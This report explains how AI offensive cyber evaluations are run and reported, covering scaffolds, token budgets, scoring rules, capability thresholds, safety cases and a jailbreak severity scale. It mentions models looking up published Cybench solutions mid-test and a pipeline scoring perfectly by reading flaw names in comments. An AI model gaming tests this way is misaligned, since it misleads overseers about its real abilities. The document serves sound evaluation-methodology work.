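# Standardized reporting of AI offensive cyber evaluation results

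## Cyber capability tests and why their results are hard to compare

A cyber capability evaluation tests an AI model's ability to perform hacking tasks. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, to judge how dangerous or useful it could be. Government institutes, commercial testing firms and university researchers also run them. Testers report their results in different forms. One gives the share of tasks the model solved, another the average number of steps it completed in a simulated attack, and another a verdict such as "moderate" risk. They also give models different tools, computing budgets and numbers of attempts. Standardized reporting aims to have all testers state the same facts about their tests, so that readers can tell whether two results are comparable and, if not, why.

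### How a test runs

A language model by itself only produces text, so testers connect it to a scaffold (also called a harness), software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. They give the model a task and a budget, which limits the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), time, money or attempts it may use. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it on a test machine and returns the output, and the model uses the output to write its next command. This continues until the model succeeds, ends the attempt or uses up the budget. The transcript, or log, is the full record of what the model wrote and did in one attempt. A grader, often a small program, then determines whether the attempt counts as a success.

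Some tests consist only of questions about security. The tests given the most weight require the model to perform a task, and they come in three main kinds. A capture-the-flag task is a staged hacking puzzle, which the model solves by finding a hidden string, the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a typical case, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must retrieve the flag from another machine on the network by any method it chooses. In an exploit-development task, the model must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. The benchmark *ExploitBench* (2026) covers 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a whole attack of many steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)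 built one called The Last Ones, which has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to takeover of a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

A model's score on one kind of test is a poor guide to its score on another. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the standards agency NIST, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 V8 flaws but completed all of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts.

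In the last stage, evaluators turn scores into a verdict. Developers usually give theirs in a system card (or model report), which describes their tests of a new model. They judge the model against a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they have said extra precautions are needed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which concerns attacks on well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI based this judgment on public and private benchmarks and expert-led trials rather than a single score. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses different thresholds and vocabulary, and assigns a "moderate" risk to the model it covers. AISI tends to describe what a model can do instead of giving a rating. For example, it concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026,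 could attack at least small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it network access.

### What can change the score of one and the same model

At least seven choices can make the results of cyber capability tests hard to compare: the model's version, the state of its safeguards, its tools, its internet access, its budget, the number of attempts, and the rule for turning attempts into a score. Many of these are part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts to bring out a model's full ability.

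The version matters because the same product name can refer to different versions of a model. Mythos Preview completed the range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a saved state of the model) under the same name, and it succeeded in 6 of 10. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that the newer checkpoint also completed a second range, which the earlier version had failed to complete.

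Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a released model from helping with attacks. Testers switch off safeguards to measure the underlying ability, but not always all of them. In one large set of runs, Anthropic removed the filters and monitoring but kept the model's safety training; at other times it tests "helpful-only" versions without that training. A model that still refuses some tasks will score lower than one that refuses none, and both results may be reported as "safeguards disabled". The figures OpenAI published for Astra came from a restricted form of access meant for defensive work, and the company noted that they do not describe the default product.

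The tools a model is given can limit or improve its performance. Meta gave its model only two basic command shells, and the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists this among the limits on its findings. *ExploitBench* ran one model, GPT-5.5, an additional time inside its vendor's own command-line software. This was a sensible check, but the other eight models did not get it. A model with internet access may also look up a published solution. When CAISI examined transcripts from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had done this three times and its o3 once.

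The budget may be the most underrated item. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to go further with more. Its average of 22 steps therefore depends on that limit, and a tester with a tenth of the budget would have published a lower average in good faith. AISI later found that raising the compute limit even changes how fast frontier AI appears to advance.

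As for attempts and scoring rules, a small invented case shows how much they can do on their own. Two testers give the same model the same ten tasks, with ten attempts at each and identical settings. The model always solves two of the tasks, solves four of them in half its attempts, and solves the other four in one attempt out of five. One tester averages over all attempts:

(2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.48

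and reports a success rate of 48 percent. The other counts a task as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Even for the hardest tasks the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, so this tester will most likely report nine or ten tasks out of ten. Neither has made an error. An attacker who can retry cheaply and unnoticed needs only one success, which speaks for the higher figure; where each failure risks discovery, the average is the better guide.

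In real reports, a model's average success rate can differ widely from the share of tasks it solves at least once. The testing firm Irregular ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ten long attack scenarios. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, gives an average success rate of 59 percent and at least one success on nine of the ten. Readers who saw only the first number would get a rather different idea of the model from readers who saw only the second. On Irregular's two other test suites, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one and 20 of 22 in the other.

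The conditions in some published tests give an idea of the spread:

| Test | Attempts per task | Budget per attempt | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 70 narrow cyber tasks | 5 | 2.5 million tokens | Average success rate |
| AISI, harder capture-the-flag tasks | 5 | 50 million tokens | Average success rate |
| CAISI and AISI, The Last Ones | 10 | 100 million tokens | Average step reached; number of complete runs |
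| *ExploitBench*, 41 browser flaws | 3 | 300 turns | Everything achieved in any of the three runs |

A turn is one pass through the scaffold's loop, and the number of tokens it uses varies. Readers therefore need the transcripts to convert the last row's budget into the units used in the other rows.

### Who publishes results and who acts on them

Developers have the earliest access to a model and the most direct use for its test results. With Astra, OpenAI delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened safeguards, and it limited who could use the model's advanced cyber abilities. But some developers publish no cyber test results. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, it included a place for the developer's own cyber results and recorded that there were none.

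AISI and CAISI test models from many developers, so they are better placed to compare them. Irregular works with OpenAI and Anthropic as well as with governments. Academics supply many of the public tests, and outside analysts try to interpret the results together. To judge a single model, Mythos Preview, the research group Epoch AI merged about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index.

Most people who read cyber test results have decisions to make and little time to check methodological details such as the token limit. Policymakers and corporate security teams rely on the results to predict what a model can do and whether they can deploy it safely, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*. In the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, British officials testing frontier models to defend government networks cite AISI's evaluations. In December 2026, the UK's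 National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience after a single AISI range result, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

### Why the matter became pressing in 2026

Loose reporting did little harm while models were weak, because an extra tool or a larger budget would hardly have made them look formidable. The best model solved 15 percent of Cybench in 2024 and 93 percent by early 2026, the steepest rise among the agent benchmarks in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The report also observes that tests meant to last for years now reach saturation within months, meaning that models score too high for the tests to separate them. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told a committee of the US Congress that Mythos Preview had then completed every Cybench task. David Slater,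 co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his firm's AI agents, with additional training and human expertise, had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks.

Harder tests have not stayed unsolved for long. No model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, but by that summer CAISI counted four publicly released closed models that had, in addition to Kimi K3. Constantin reported that AISI then spent five months building a better-defended range, Zero Energy, which was solved the first time the institute used it.

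When models score near the top of a scale, small differences in test conditions can determine how they compare. Each Cybench task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so a model at 93 percent is about three tasks short of a perfect score, and it might solve those three with a doubled budget or a solution found online. Stanford HAI already judges comparisons between models unreliable, because developers use nonstandard prompting and disclose less than they did. Comparison gets harder as public tests become too easy, because testers turn to private ones that outsiders cannot repeat and can judge only from the written report. OpenAI built an internal set of 20 recent browser flaws, and US agencies had until August 1, 2026 to establish a classified benchmarking process.

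A disagreement over Mythos Preview shows how the use of different measures affects public debate. In June 2026, Chris Meserole testified that the newest models' cyber abilities followed a long-standing trend and were not a sudden jump. He directs the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Yet AISI, which tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, had found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 well above its own trend lines. Those lines already assumed that task length doubled every 8 months in one estimate and every 4.7 months in a later one, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. The three used different measures, but a legislator who heard only their conclusions could not have known that. One of Meserole's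 two measures, the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, tests programming rather than hacking.

### Shared tests, shared methods and shared reports

ExploitBench comes close to being a shared test, in which everyone uses the same tasks. The academics who created it, OpenAI, Anthropic and the two government institutes have all used it, but their figures are still not directly comparable. *ExploitBench* combines the best of three runs in its headline number, to show the most a model could do within a fixed number of turns. CAISI published a success rate with a margin of error, and tested American models with their safeguards disabled. OpenAI reported 100 percent for Astra under restricted access, then built its internal set out of concern about contamination, the possibility that the test material was in a model's training data.

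A shared method fixes the settings as well. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on Cybench and a second benchmark. For the baseline, they agreed on ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the same two tools and the same setting for output randomness. This is the surest way to make results comparable, and it suits institutes that can coordinate. But a fixed method becomes outdated, as a fixed test does. In April 2026, AISI allowed twenty times as many tokens for its harder capture-the-flag tasks. A developer that kept the older limit to make its results comparable would probably understate its newest model's capabilities.

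Under shared reporting, testers still choose their own tasks and settings, but they state those choices in the same terms. That freedom is worth keeping because, as Meserole plausibly argues, no single benchmark can capture what these models can do, and the field needs automated tests, expert exercises and studies of human users side by side. With tests this varied, each one needs to be described openly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) makes clarity about design, scoring and difficulty a condition for using evaluations in risk governance. In the invented case above, one line on the scoring rule in a common report form would have explained the gap between 48 percent and nine tasks out of ten, though it would not have made the two results equal.

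A full account of a successful cyber test may help an attacker, a risk that openness does not carry in most other fields. This is an information hazard, a danger that arises from the spread of true information. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in widely used software during its tests, and Irregular described them only in general terms because some may still be present in systems that people use. One option is to divide a report into reporting tiers, with the level of detail matched to each audience, so that the public, trusted experts and cleared officials each receive as much as they can safely use.

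## Stating what the results are meant to show

A score on a cyber test measures how a model performed on particular tasks under particular conditions. Readers usually want to use it to judge something broader, such as whether the model would let an amateur break into a hospital's network. A report therefore has to state the claim that the score supports and explain how the score supports it. Otherwise, readers who accept the same numbers can draw opposite conclusions from them.

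### From threat model to threshold

The argument begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack what, by which steps, and where an AI model would help. Testers choose tasks to represent some of those steps, run the model on them and obtain a score, which someone then compares with a capability threshold. A mistake at any stage affects the conclusion. If the concern is criminals attacking a company with an alert security team, but the tasks come from a cyber range without defenders, even a perfect score doesn't show whether the model would help criminals get past that team.

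The threat model should cover the attacker's skill and resources, the target and its defenses, the expected harm, and the step at which a model's help would matter most. For each task, the author should explain why success is evidence about that step and how the task differs from the step in a real attack. The score needs a baseline, such as what the same attacker could do with a search engine and ordinary hacking tools. The author should also quote the threshold's exact wording, state which result would have counted as reaching it, and say who made the decision. It is best to decide which result counts before the test, so that the scores can't influence the choice.

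The evidence needed also depends on whether the author claims that a model has a dangerous ability or that it lacks one. One convincing demonstration may establish that the model has the ability, but to establish that it doesn't, the author must persuade readers that the testers tried hard enough to elicit the ability and that a real attack would be no easier than the tasks. For example, a model's failure at step 12 of a cyber range is weak evidence of its limits if a real attacker could have done that step by hand.

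### What the Frontier Model Forum has proposed

The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum have been writing down their shared practice since 2024. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, a short brief from July of that year, is very general and covers all kinds of risk, but two of its recommendations concern what a result can show. It says developers should test the whole system, with its safeguards, as well as the underlying model, because the two behave differently. It also says they should consider measuring marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with something like web search.

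The Forum acknowledges in the brief that openness about data, methods and analysis lets outsiders reproduce a test and judge its validity, but warns that it can also spread hazardous information, help developers game the test, and leak the questions into future training data. It suggests publishing some of the prompts and withholding the rest. The Forum later drew up reporting tiers for biology. The brief does not list facts that every report should include.

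The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025) sorts the arguments that developers make from test results. In a relative assessment, they compare a new model with one they have already judged. In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify an obstacle that stops most attackers, and testers check whether the model removes it. This argument depends on the experts' choice of obstacle, since a model that fails the test may still help an attacker in a way that nobody tested. In a threat simulation, testers run a large part of an attack, with and without the model, and measure the difference. They don't have to guess the obstacle, but the experiment is expensive, and the organizers do some of the attacker's work when they set it up, such as deciding on the goal.

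For bottleneck assessments, the Forum says a written account may explain how the developer chose its cut-off, why a given performance does or does not remove the obstacle, and how performance relates to risk. The account may also include error margins and an analysis of whether the testers brought out the model's full ability. These are the right items, and an author who supplied them all would explain most of the chain. But the Forum only says that the account may include them, and it does not say that the account should be public. It treats preregistration, in which testers write down their method and scoring rules in advance, as optional and sometimes undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in a new test only while running it. That is a fair worry, though testers can preregister a plan and then report any changes.

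The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) applies this scheme to hacking. Its authors want each threat scenario to specify the attacker, the flaws exploited, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated impact. Companies should also state their assumptions about the tools and skills an attacker needs. Among the strongest signs that a model may have reached a threshold, the Forum counts doing any of these much better than other available resources:

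- planning an attack;
- finding and exploiting a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about;
- developing complex malware;
- gaining further privileges inside a network;
- attacking a hardened target without human help.

The Forum advises against basing a conclusion on a single test, and concedes that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. It asks companies only to "consider" making the link between threat and task explicit. It gives SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, as an example of a test that a company might link to a threat. Skill at repairing software is related to skill at attacking it, but an author who relied on that link would have to defend it. The Forum's members also have few benchmarks in common. In a partial list of nine public benchmarks that they cite in their own reports, seven appear in only one company's reports, and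 none appears in the reports of more than three companies.

Each company therefore still decides which tests to run, how much evidence is enough, and which safeguards are adequate. Two members could follow all three documents and publish results that readers couldn't compare.

### Where the members' thresholds agree and differ

The Frontier Model Forum's cyber report describes its members' thresholds as of January 2026 and identifies two capabilities that most of them include: giving people with little expertise substantial help in sophisticated attacks, and carrying out whole attacks without human involvement. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a marker. The table shortens the wording and, for the two companies with several levels, shows only the level called "High".

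| Company | Who acts | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled attacker with the model's help | Finding new, high-value flaws and automating their exploitation |
| Anthropic | An attacker of unspecified skill, or the model | Sophisticated destructive attacks, for example with new zero-days or complex malware |
| Google DeepMind | An attacker of unspecified skill with the model's help | High-impact attacks that add expected harm at severe scale |
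| Meta | Mostly the model itself | Taking over a well-protected corporate network; exploiting critical zero-days before defenders can patch them; fraud that does widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft | An attacker of low to medium skill with the model's help | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks, including on critical infrastructure |
| OpenAI | Mostly the model itself | Whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or finding and exploiting flaws of operational use |

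The differences are large enough that the same model could reach one company's threshold but not another's. A model that can take over a fully patched corporate network by stealing login sessions, but cannot find new software flaws, would reach Meta's threshold for corporate networks and probably OpenAI's "High", but not Amazon's, which concerns new flaws. The companies could all report honestly and still seem to contradict one another.

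The names of levels are also ambiguous, so a report that gives only the word "Critical" leaves out most of the claim. Microsoft's "Critical" includes meaningful help for a low-skilled person in identifying and exploiting major vulnerabilities. OpenAI's "Critical", the level it announced for Astra, requires much more: zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or new attack strategies that the model devises and carries out from a high-level goal.

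Google DeepMind's threshold raises a different difficulty because it refers to expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well defenders would respond. No test of a model can measure either. Vague adjectives are a problem for everyone. The Forum acknowledges that companies must use their own judgment about what help is "significant", and that there is little agreement on what "state of the art" security means. Until these terms have agreed meanings, an author can at least state how the company interpreted them when it reached its verdict.

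### Comparing a new model with an old one

Relative assessment requires the fewest resources of the Frontier Model Forum's methods, and developers can often complete it in days. The Forum describes two ways in which it can show that a new model poses acceptable risk. The new model may be less capable than one the developer already judged safe without safeguards, or it may be about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, provided that the developer applies similar safeguards again. In both cases the developer relies on an earlier safety judgment, so the report has to show that this reliance is justified.

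Both models must have attempted the same version of the same tasks, with the same prompts, tools and budget. If the testers improved their scaffold between the two runs, they will overstate the new model's advance. The safest course is to run the old model again. The author should also report whether low scores came from refusals, whether either model had seen the tasks in training, and whether both models were at a comparable stage of development. If the argument depends on safeguards, the author needs to show that these are still equivalent, because a filter that caught most misuse of the old model may catch less with the new one.

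None of this helps if the earlier verdict was wrong or is now out of date. The Forum notes that people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, and suggests that developers treat a verdict as valid for a limited time. So the report should name the reference model and give the date of its full assessment and the evidence behind it. A year on sale without a known disaster is some reassurance about the old model, but it doesn't replace a full assessment.

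Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a large cumulative rise. If a developer considers a rise of up to 3 percentage points too small to require a full assessment, the score could rise by 15 points over five releases without one. Comparing each model with the last one that was fully assessed avoids this. The Forum also mentions setting in advance a rise in performance or a period of time that triggers a deeper look.

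The method also needs tests that the models have not saturated, since equal scores near the top are poor evidence of equal ability. Relative assessment suits models well behind the frontier, as the Forum recognizes, but it is a weak basis for clearing the most capable ones. It also cannot account for a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer through its screen, that the old tasks did not require.

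### Writing the argument out

To see how to get from a task score to a threshold claim, suppose, as an invented example, that a developer has a threshold much like Amazon's. A model reaches it by giving a moderately skilled attacker material help, beyond public tools, in finding and exploiting new, high-value flaws. The testers pick 20 programs, each with a serious flaw that became public only after the model's training ended. Working alone, the model finds and exploits 6 of the 20 flaws. Volunteers with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking find and exploit an average of 1 with their usual tools and 7 when they also have the model.

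The threshold is about help to people, so the evidence for it is the rise from 1 to 7, although the 6 is the number most likely to end up in a headline. Whether six more programs amount to "material" help depends on a rule that the developer should have set beforehand. The model has reached the threshold if the rule was a gain of at least five programs, but not if assisted volunteers had to solve half the programs. Either rule is defensible, and readers can dispute it if they can see it. The author must also give reasons for thinking that these 20 flaws resemble the high-value ones an attacker would look for.

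*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl, Schuett et al., 2024) offers a way to set out such an argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The paper's template for cyber risk begins with the claim that a model lacks the abilities that would make its risk unacceptable. A developer using the template breaks this claim into narrower ones about particular ways of causing harm, derives tasks from each, defines the test conditions, and attaches the results. At every level, the developer also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim above it. In the invented case, the developer that wanted to clear its model would have to write down why a rise from 1 to 7 is not material help, which would be harder than leaving the reader to assume it.

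The template dates from a time when developers could plausibly argue that their best models couldn't do much damage. If a model exceeds the threshold, the template's opening claim is false, and the developer has to argue from safeguards or restricted access instead. The template's layout is still useful for this argument, but capability tests can supply only part of the evidence.

A safety case shows how the claims depend on one another, but not how strongly the evidence supports them. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* recommends Bayesian networks for this, and uses AI-assisted phishing as its example. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities depend on which and probabilities showing how strongly. New evidence about one quantity changes the estimates of the others.

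The simplest possible network has two parts, the model's true ability and the test result. Say the developer in the invented case thought beforehand that there was a 30 percent chance that the model would give real attackers material help. It expects a result as strong as the one it got 90 percent of the time if the model does give such help, and 30 percent of the time if it does not. The probability after the test is then

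(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.56

or 56 percent. A critic may object that the volunteers were unusually good at using AI, so that the result would have occurred 60 percent of the time even with a model that offers real attackers little. Replacing the last 0.3 with 0.6 brings the answer down to 39 percent. The two now know exactly what they disagree about, which is more than most disputes over a system card achieve.

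The drawback is that many of these probabilities have to come from expert judgment, and they look more precise in print than they are. Authors also cannot use a network to decide what probability of danger is too high. Most authors would do well to write out the claims first and add probabilities where they have some basis for them.

### Rating what a jailbreak makes possible

All of this concerns the model's underlying ability. What the public can do with a released model also depends on jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards and range from trivial to very dangerous. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (Resilient Cyber, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on June 30, 2026 that it and several other companies had begun work on a common measure of how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic made the announcement as it brought back its model Fable 5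 after a brief suspension over export controls. Quartz (2026) reported that the partners included Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

The result is a rating scale, so it is a benchmark only in a loose sense. In the draft that Anthropic published, a jailbreak receives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four points:

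- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different tasks it works on;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack;
- how easily an attacker could obtain it.

If the gain over existing tools is zero, the assessor stops there and assigns CJS-0. Otherwise the sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower.

Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but the same output rates zero today because every scanner detects it. Any claim in a capability report about how much a model helps an attacker therefore needs a date and a list of the tools used for comparison. The report should also give the four scores along with the total, because a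 modest gain from a well-known technique could otherwise look much like an expert-level gain from one that is still secret.

In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* that the Frontier Model Forum was proposing a jailbreak rating in the style of CVSS, the security industry's system for scoring ordinary software flaws. The proposed rating covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four points. All four companies named in the summer belong to the Forum, so this is very probably the same effort, now run through the Forum.

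### Whether companies should write their own rules

An industry body has an incentive to write rules that its members already meet, and the Frontier Model Forum's documents give some evidence that it has done so. The Forum based them on discussions among its member companies, describes those companies' existing practice, and phrases most of its advice as something developers "may" do or could "consider" doing. Its account of the consensus on cyber thresholds is so broad that no member would have to reword its own thresholds. Common approaches to thresholds are still only an aim in the Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*.

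In the Forum's defense, only its members know how this work is done. Outsiders could hardly have written its advice on testing unfinished versions of a model, or on keeping special versions that seldom refuse requests. The Forum is also franker than one would expect of a body that only wanted to flatter its members. It admits that developers seldom properly check that benchmarks are valid, and that their results are hard to compare because they differ in how they bring out a model's abilities.

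That is a good argument for involving the companies, but a much weaker one for letting them make the final decision. Experience with jailbreaks supports this view. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave writes that developers listen to reports from his non-profit, FAR.AI, but dispute how severe the findings are and alone set the timetable for fixes. A common scale would give both sides the same terms, but the developer could still assign the scores. The think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity.

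The companies outside the Forum may need rules more than its members do. The three companies that received failing grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, are all non-members. Following even the Forum's present advice would probably improve their reports. An outside body could improve the members' reports considerably by requiring the items that the Forum lists as optional, above all the reasons for each cut-off.

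## Describing the model, its tools and the effort spent on it

Even a well-argued cut-off is of little use to readers who do not know how hard the testers tried to reach it. Suppose a developer sets the cut-off at half of a set of hacking tasks, and its model solves a quarter of them. The model may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it a clumsy prompt, no debugger and too few tokens. Every capability score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, since no tester can prove that nobody else would do better, and the bound is looser when the testers put little work into elicitation. Readers can judge how loose it is if the testers describe the model, its tools and the effort they spent.

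High scores need the same description, because the scaffold may have done much of the work.

### How much of a score belongs to the model

Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, tried to separate a model's contribution from that of the software around it. They wrote a program of about 550 lines and planted nine security flaws in it, each of a different type. Their model had only 1.2 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), few enough to run on a laptop. In the full pipeline, several copies of the model read the source code, helped by a pattern matcher that flagged suspicious lines. The pipeline also fed the program malformed inputs, starting from a set the researchers had written by hand, while a memory checker monitored for crashes. The full pipeline found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

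The researchers then switched off the pattern matcher, the handwritten inputs and a layer that corrected the model's labels. Without these, the model found two of the nine flaws when it only had to cite a line that contained one, and none when it had to write an input that crashed the program. Some of the inputs it wrote contained only placeholder text.

As the researchers say, the perfect score means little by itself, because they had revised the pipeline against these same nine flaws through five versions. One early version reached 100 percent by reading the flaws' names in source code comments. The experiment does measure the difference between nine and zero with the model and target held fixed, so a report that credited the nine to the model would have been badly wrong.

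This evidence comes from one small program and one very weak model, which is too little to conclude that scaffolds generally matter more than models. Riegler and colleagues never varied the size of the model and don't claim this. They do cite a study of a stronger model in which the pass rate on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20 to 80 percent, depending on the scaffold. However, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that an existing hacking scaffold called cochise became 16 to 25 times more successful with the models that came out around November 2025. Changing either the model or the scaffold can apparently change the result many times over, so a score describes the combination of the two.

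Whether to separate the model's contribution from that of its tools depends on the decision being made. A hospital that fears an attack has reason to care about the whole pipeline, since an attacker could use all of it. An official deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know how much worse the pipeline would be with another model. For the official's decision, the author should list every component that does security work itself, such as a scanner or a stock of ready-made exploits, and if possible give the score with and without them.

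Someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or a better understanding of the model's strengths can exceed the developer's result. Riegler and colleagues therefore want developers to publish capability figures as lower bounds and to disclose the elicitation conditions, so that others can see what nobody has tried yet. This seems a modest demand, since developers can still argue that the bound is tight, as long as they give reasons.

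### What a larger budget reveals

The budget is the elicitation choice with the best evidence behind it. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published results from running some of their private cyber tasks with much larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models could productively use 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were still unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved before 50 million. To get that far, the models needed a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work, because the full record would not have fitted into the amount of text a model can consider at once.

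Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so that each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points. AISI illustrates the consequence with a model that solves 5 percent of tasks at 2 million tokens and might solve 30 percent at 50 million. Going from 2 to 50 million takes log₂(25), or about 4.6, doublings, so each one adds

(30 − 5) / 4.6 ≈ 5.4 percentage points.

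At that rate, another doubling to 100 million tokens would bring the model to about 35 percent. Each further gain of the same size takes twice as many tokens as the one before. The tester has to set a limit somewhere, and that limit may determine whether the model crosses a threshold.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, a 32-step corporate network (The Last Ones) and a 7-step industrial control system. Performance again rose with the logarithm of the token budget, and the researchers saw no plateau. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

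AISI later found, in *More compute, more capability*, that a low token budget affects some models and tasks more than others. The paper measures a model's 80 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes four times out of five. For the best current models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimated horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. By AISI's earlier account, the longest task in the suite takes a person 12 hours, so the upper figure seems to be partly extrapolation. Long tasks need more tokens, and an agent already uses millions on a task that takes a person an hour, so a cap cuts off the hardest tasks first. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones do, so a low cap understates their improvement over older models. Over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60 percent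 steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

Cost is a weaker reason for small token budgets than one might expect. In the March tests, AISI paid about $10 for an average run at the 50-million-token limit, and less than $60 for the most expensive. At that average, five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $5,000, which is a lot for a university group but trivial for a leading developer. To help testers choose a budget, Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at small budgets, falls as more attempts succeed, and rises again when extra tokens only prolong runs that will fail. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible estimate of what a thrifty attacker would spend. It is less suitable as the limit for testing the most a model can do, because a state with a valuable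 target would also pay for solutions that take more tokens.

AISI asks testers to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, and to show scores as a curve over the budget instead of a single number. If the tester records how many tokens each successful attempt had used when it succeeded, one set of long runs also gives the success rate at every smaller budget, at least if the model did not know its limit and plan around it. Readers can then see whether the score was still climbing when the runs ended. If it was, the score is a loose lower bound on the model's capability. A flat curve is some evidence that more tokens alone would not have helped.

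### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

The closest thing to an official American guide to running such tests is NIST's draft AI 800-2, released on January 30, 2026 and announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It covers tests of bare language models and agents in which the tasks are fixed and software scores the results. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems, and following it is voluntary.

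CAISI divides the work into three stages: defining the objective and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes all three. According to the comment, testers first state what they want to learn and choose benchmarks that can measure it. High-stakes risk assessments may focus on a model's best or worst behavior instead of its average. Testers then design a protocol, considering whether results will be comparable, whether conditions resemble real use, what the test costs, and how far to optimize performance (NIST's term for elicitation). They document the protocol's settings, such as the number of trials per task, and check how sensitive the results are to the prompt's wording. They also track results and look for bugs.

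When they report, testers share the details and data of the evaluation, consider giving results for each task as well as totals, and qualify their claims. CAISI lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. For a cyber report, the results for each task may be the most valuable of these, because they show whether a model fails at, say, every task involving cryptography, which a total would hide.

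The Princeton researchers praise the draft's structure but want it to deal more fully with reliability. They had run 14 leading models more than 500 times in all, and found that the same agent often succeeded and failed at the same task under identical conditions. Trivial changes in the wording of an instruction could also make an agent fail. The draft treats the number of trials as a setting to weigh against cost, but the researchers ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also ask it to have testers deliberately vary the prompt, the data formats and the infrastructure.

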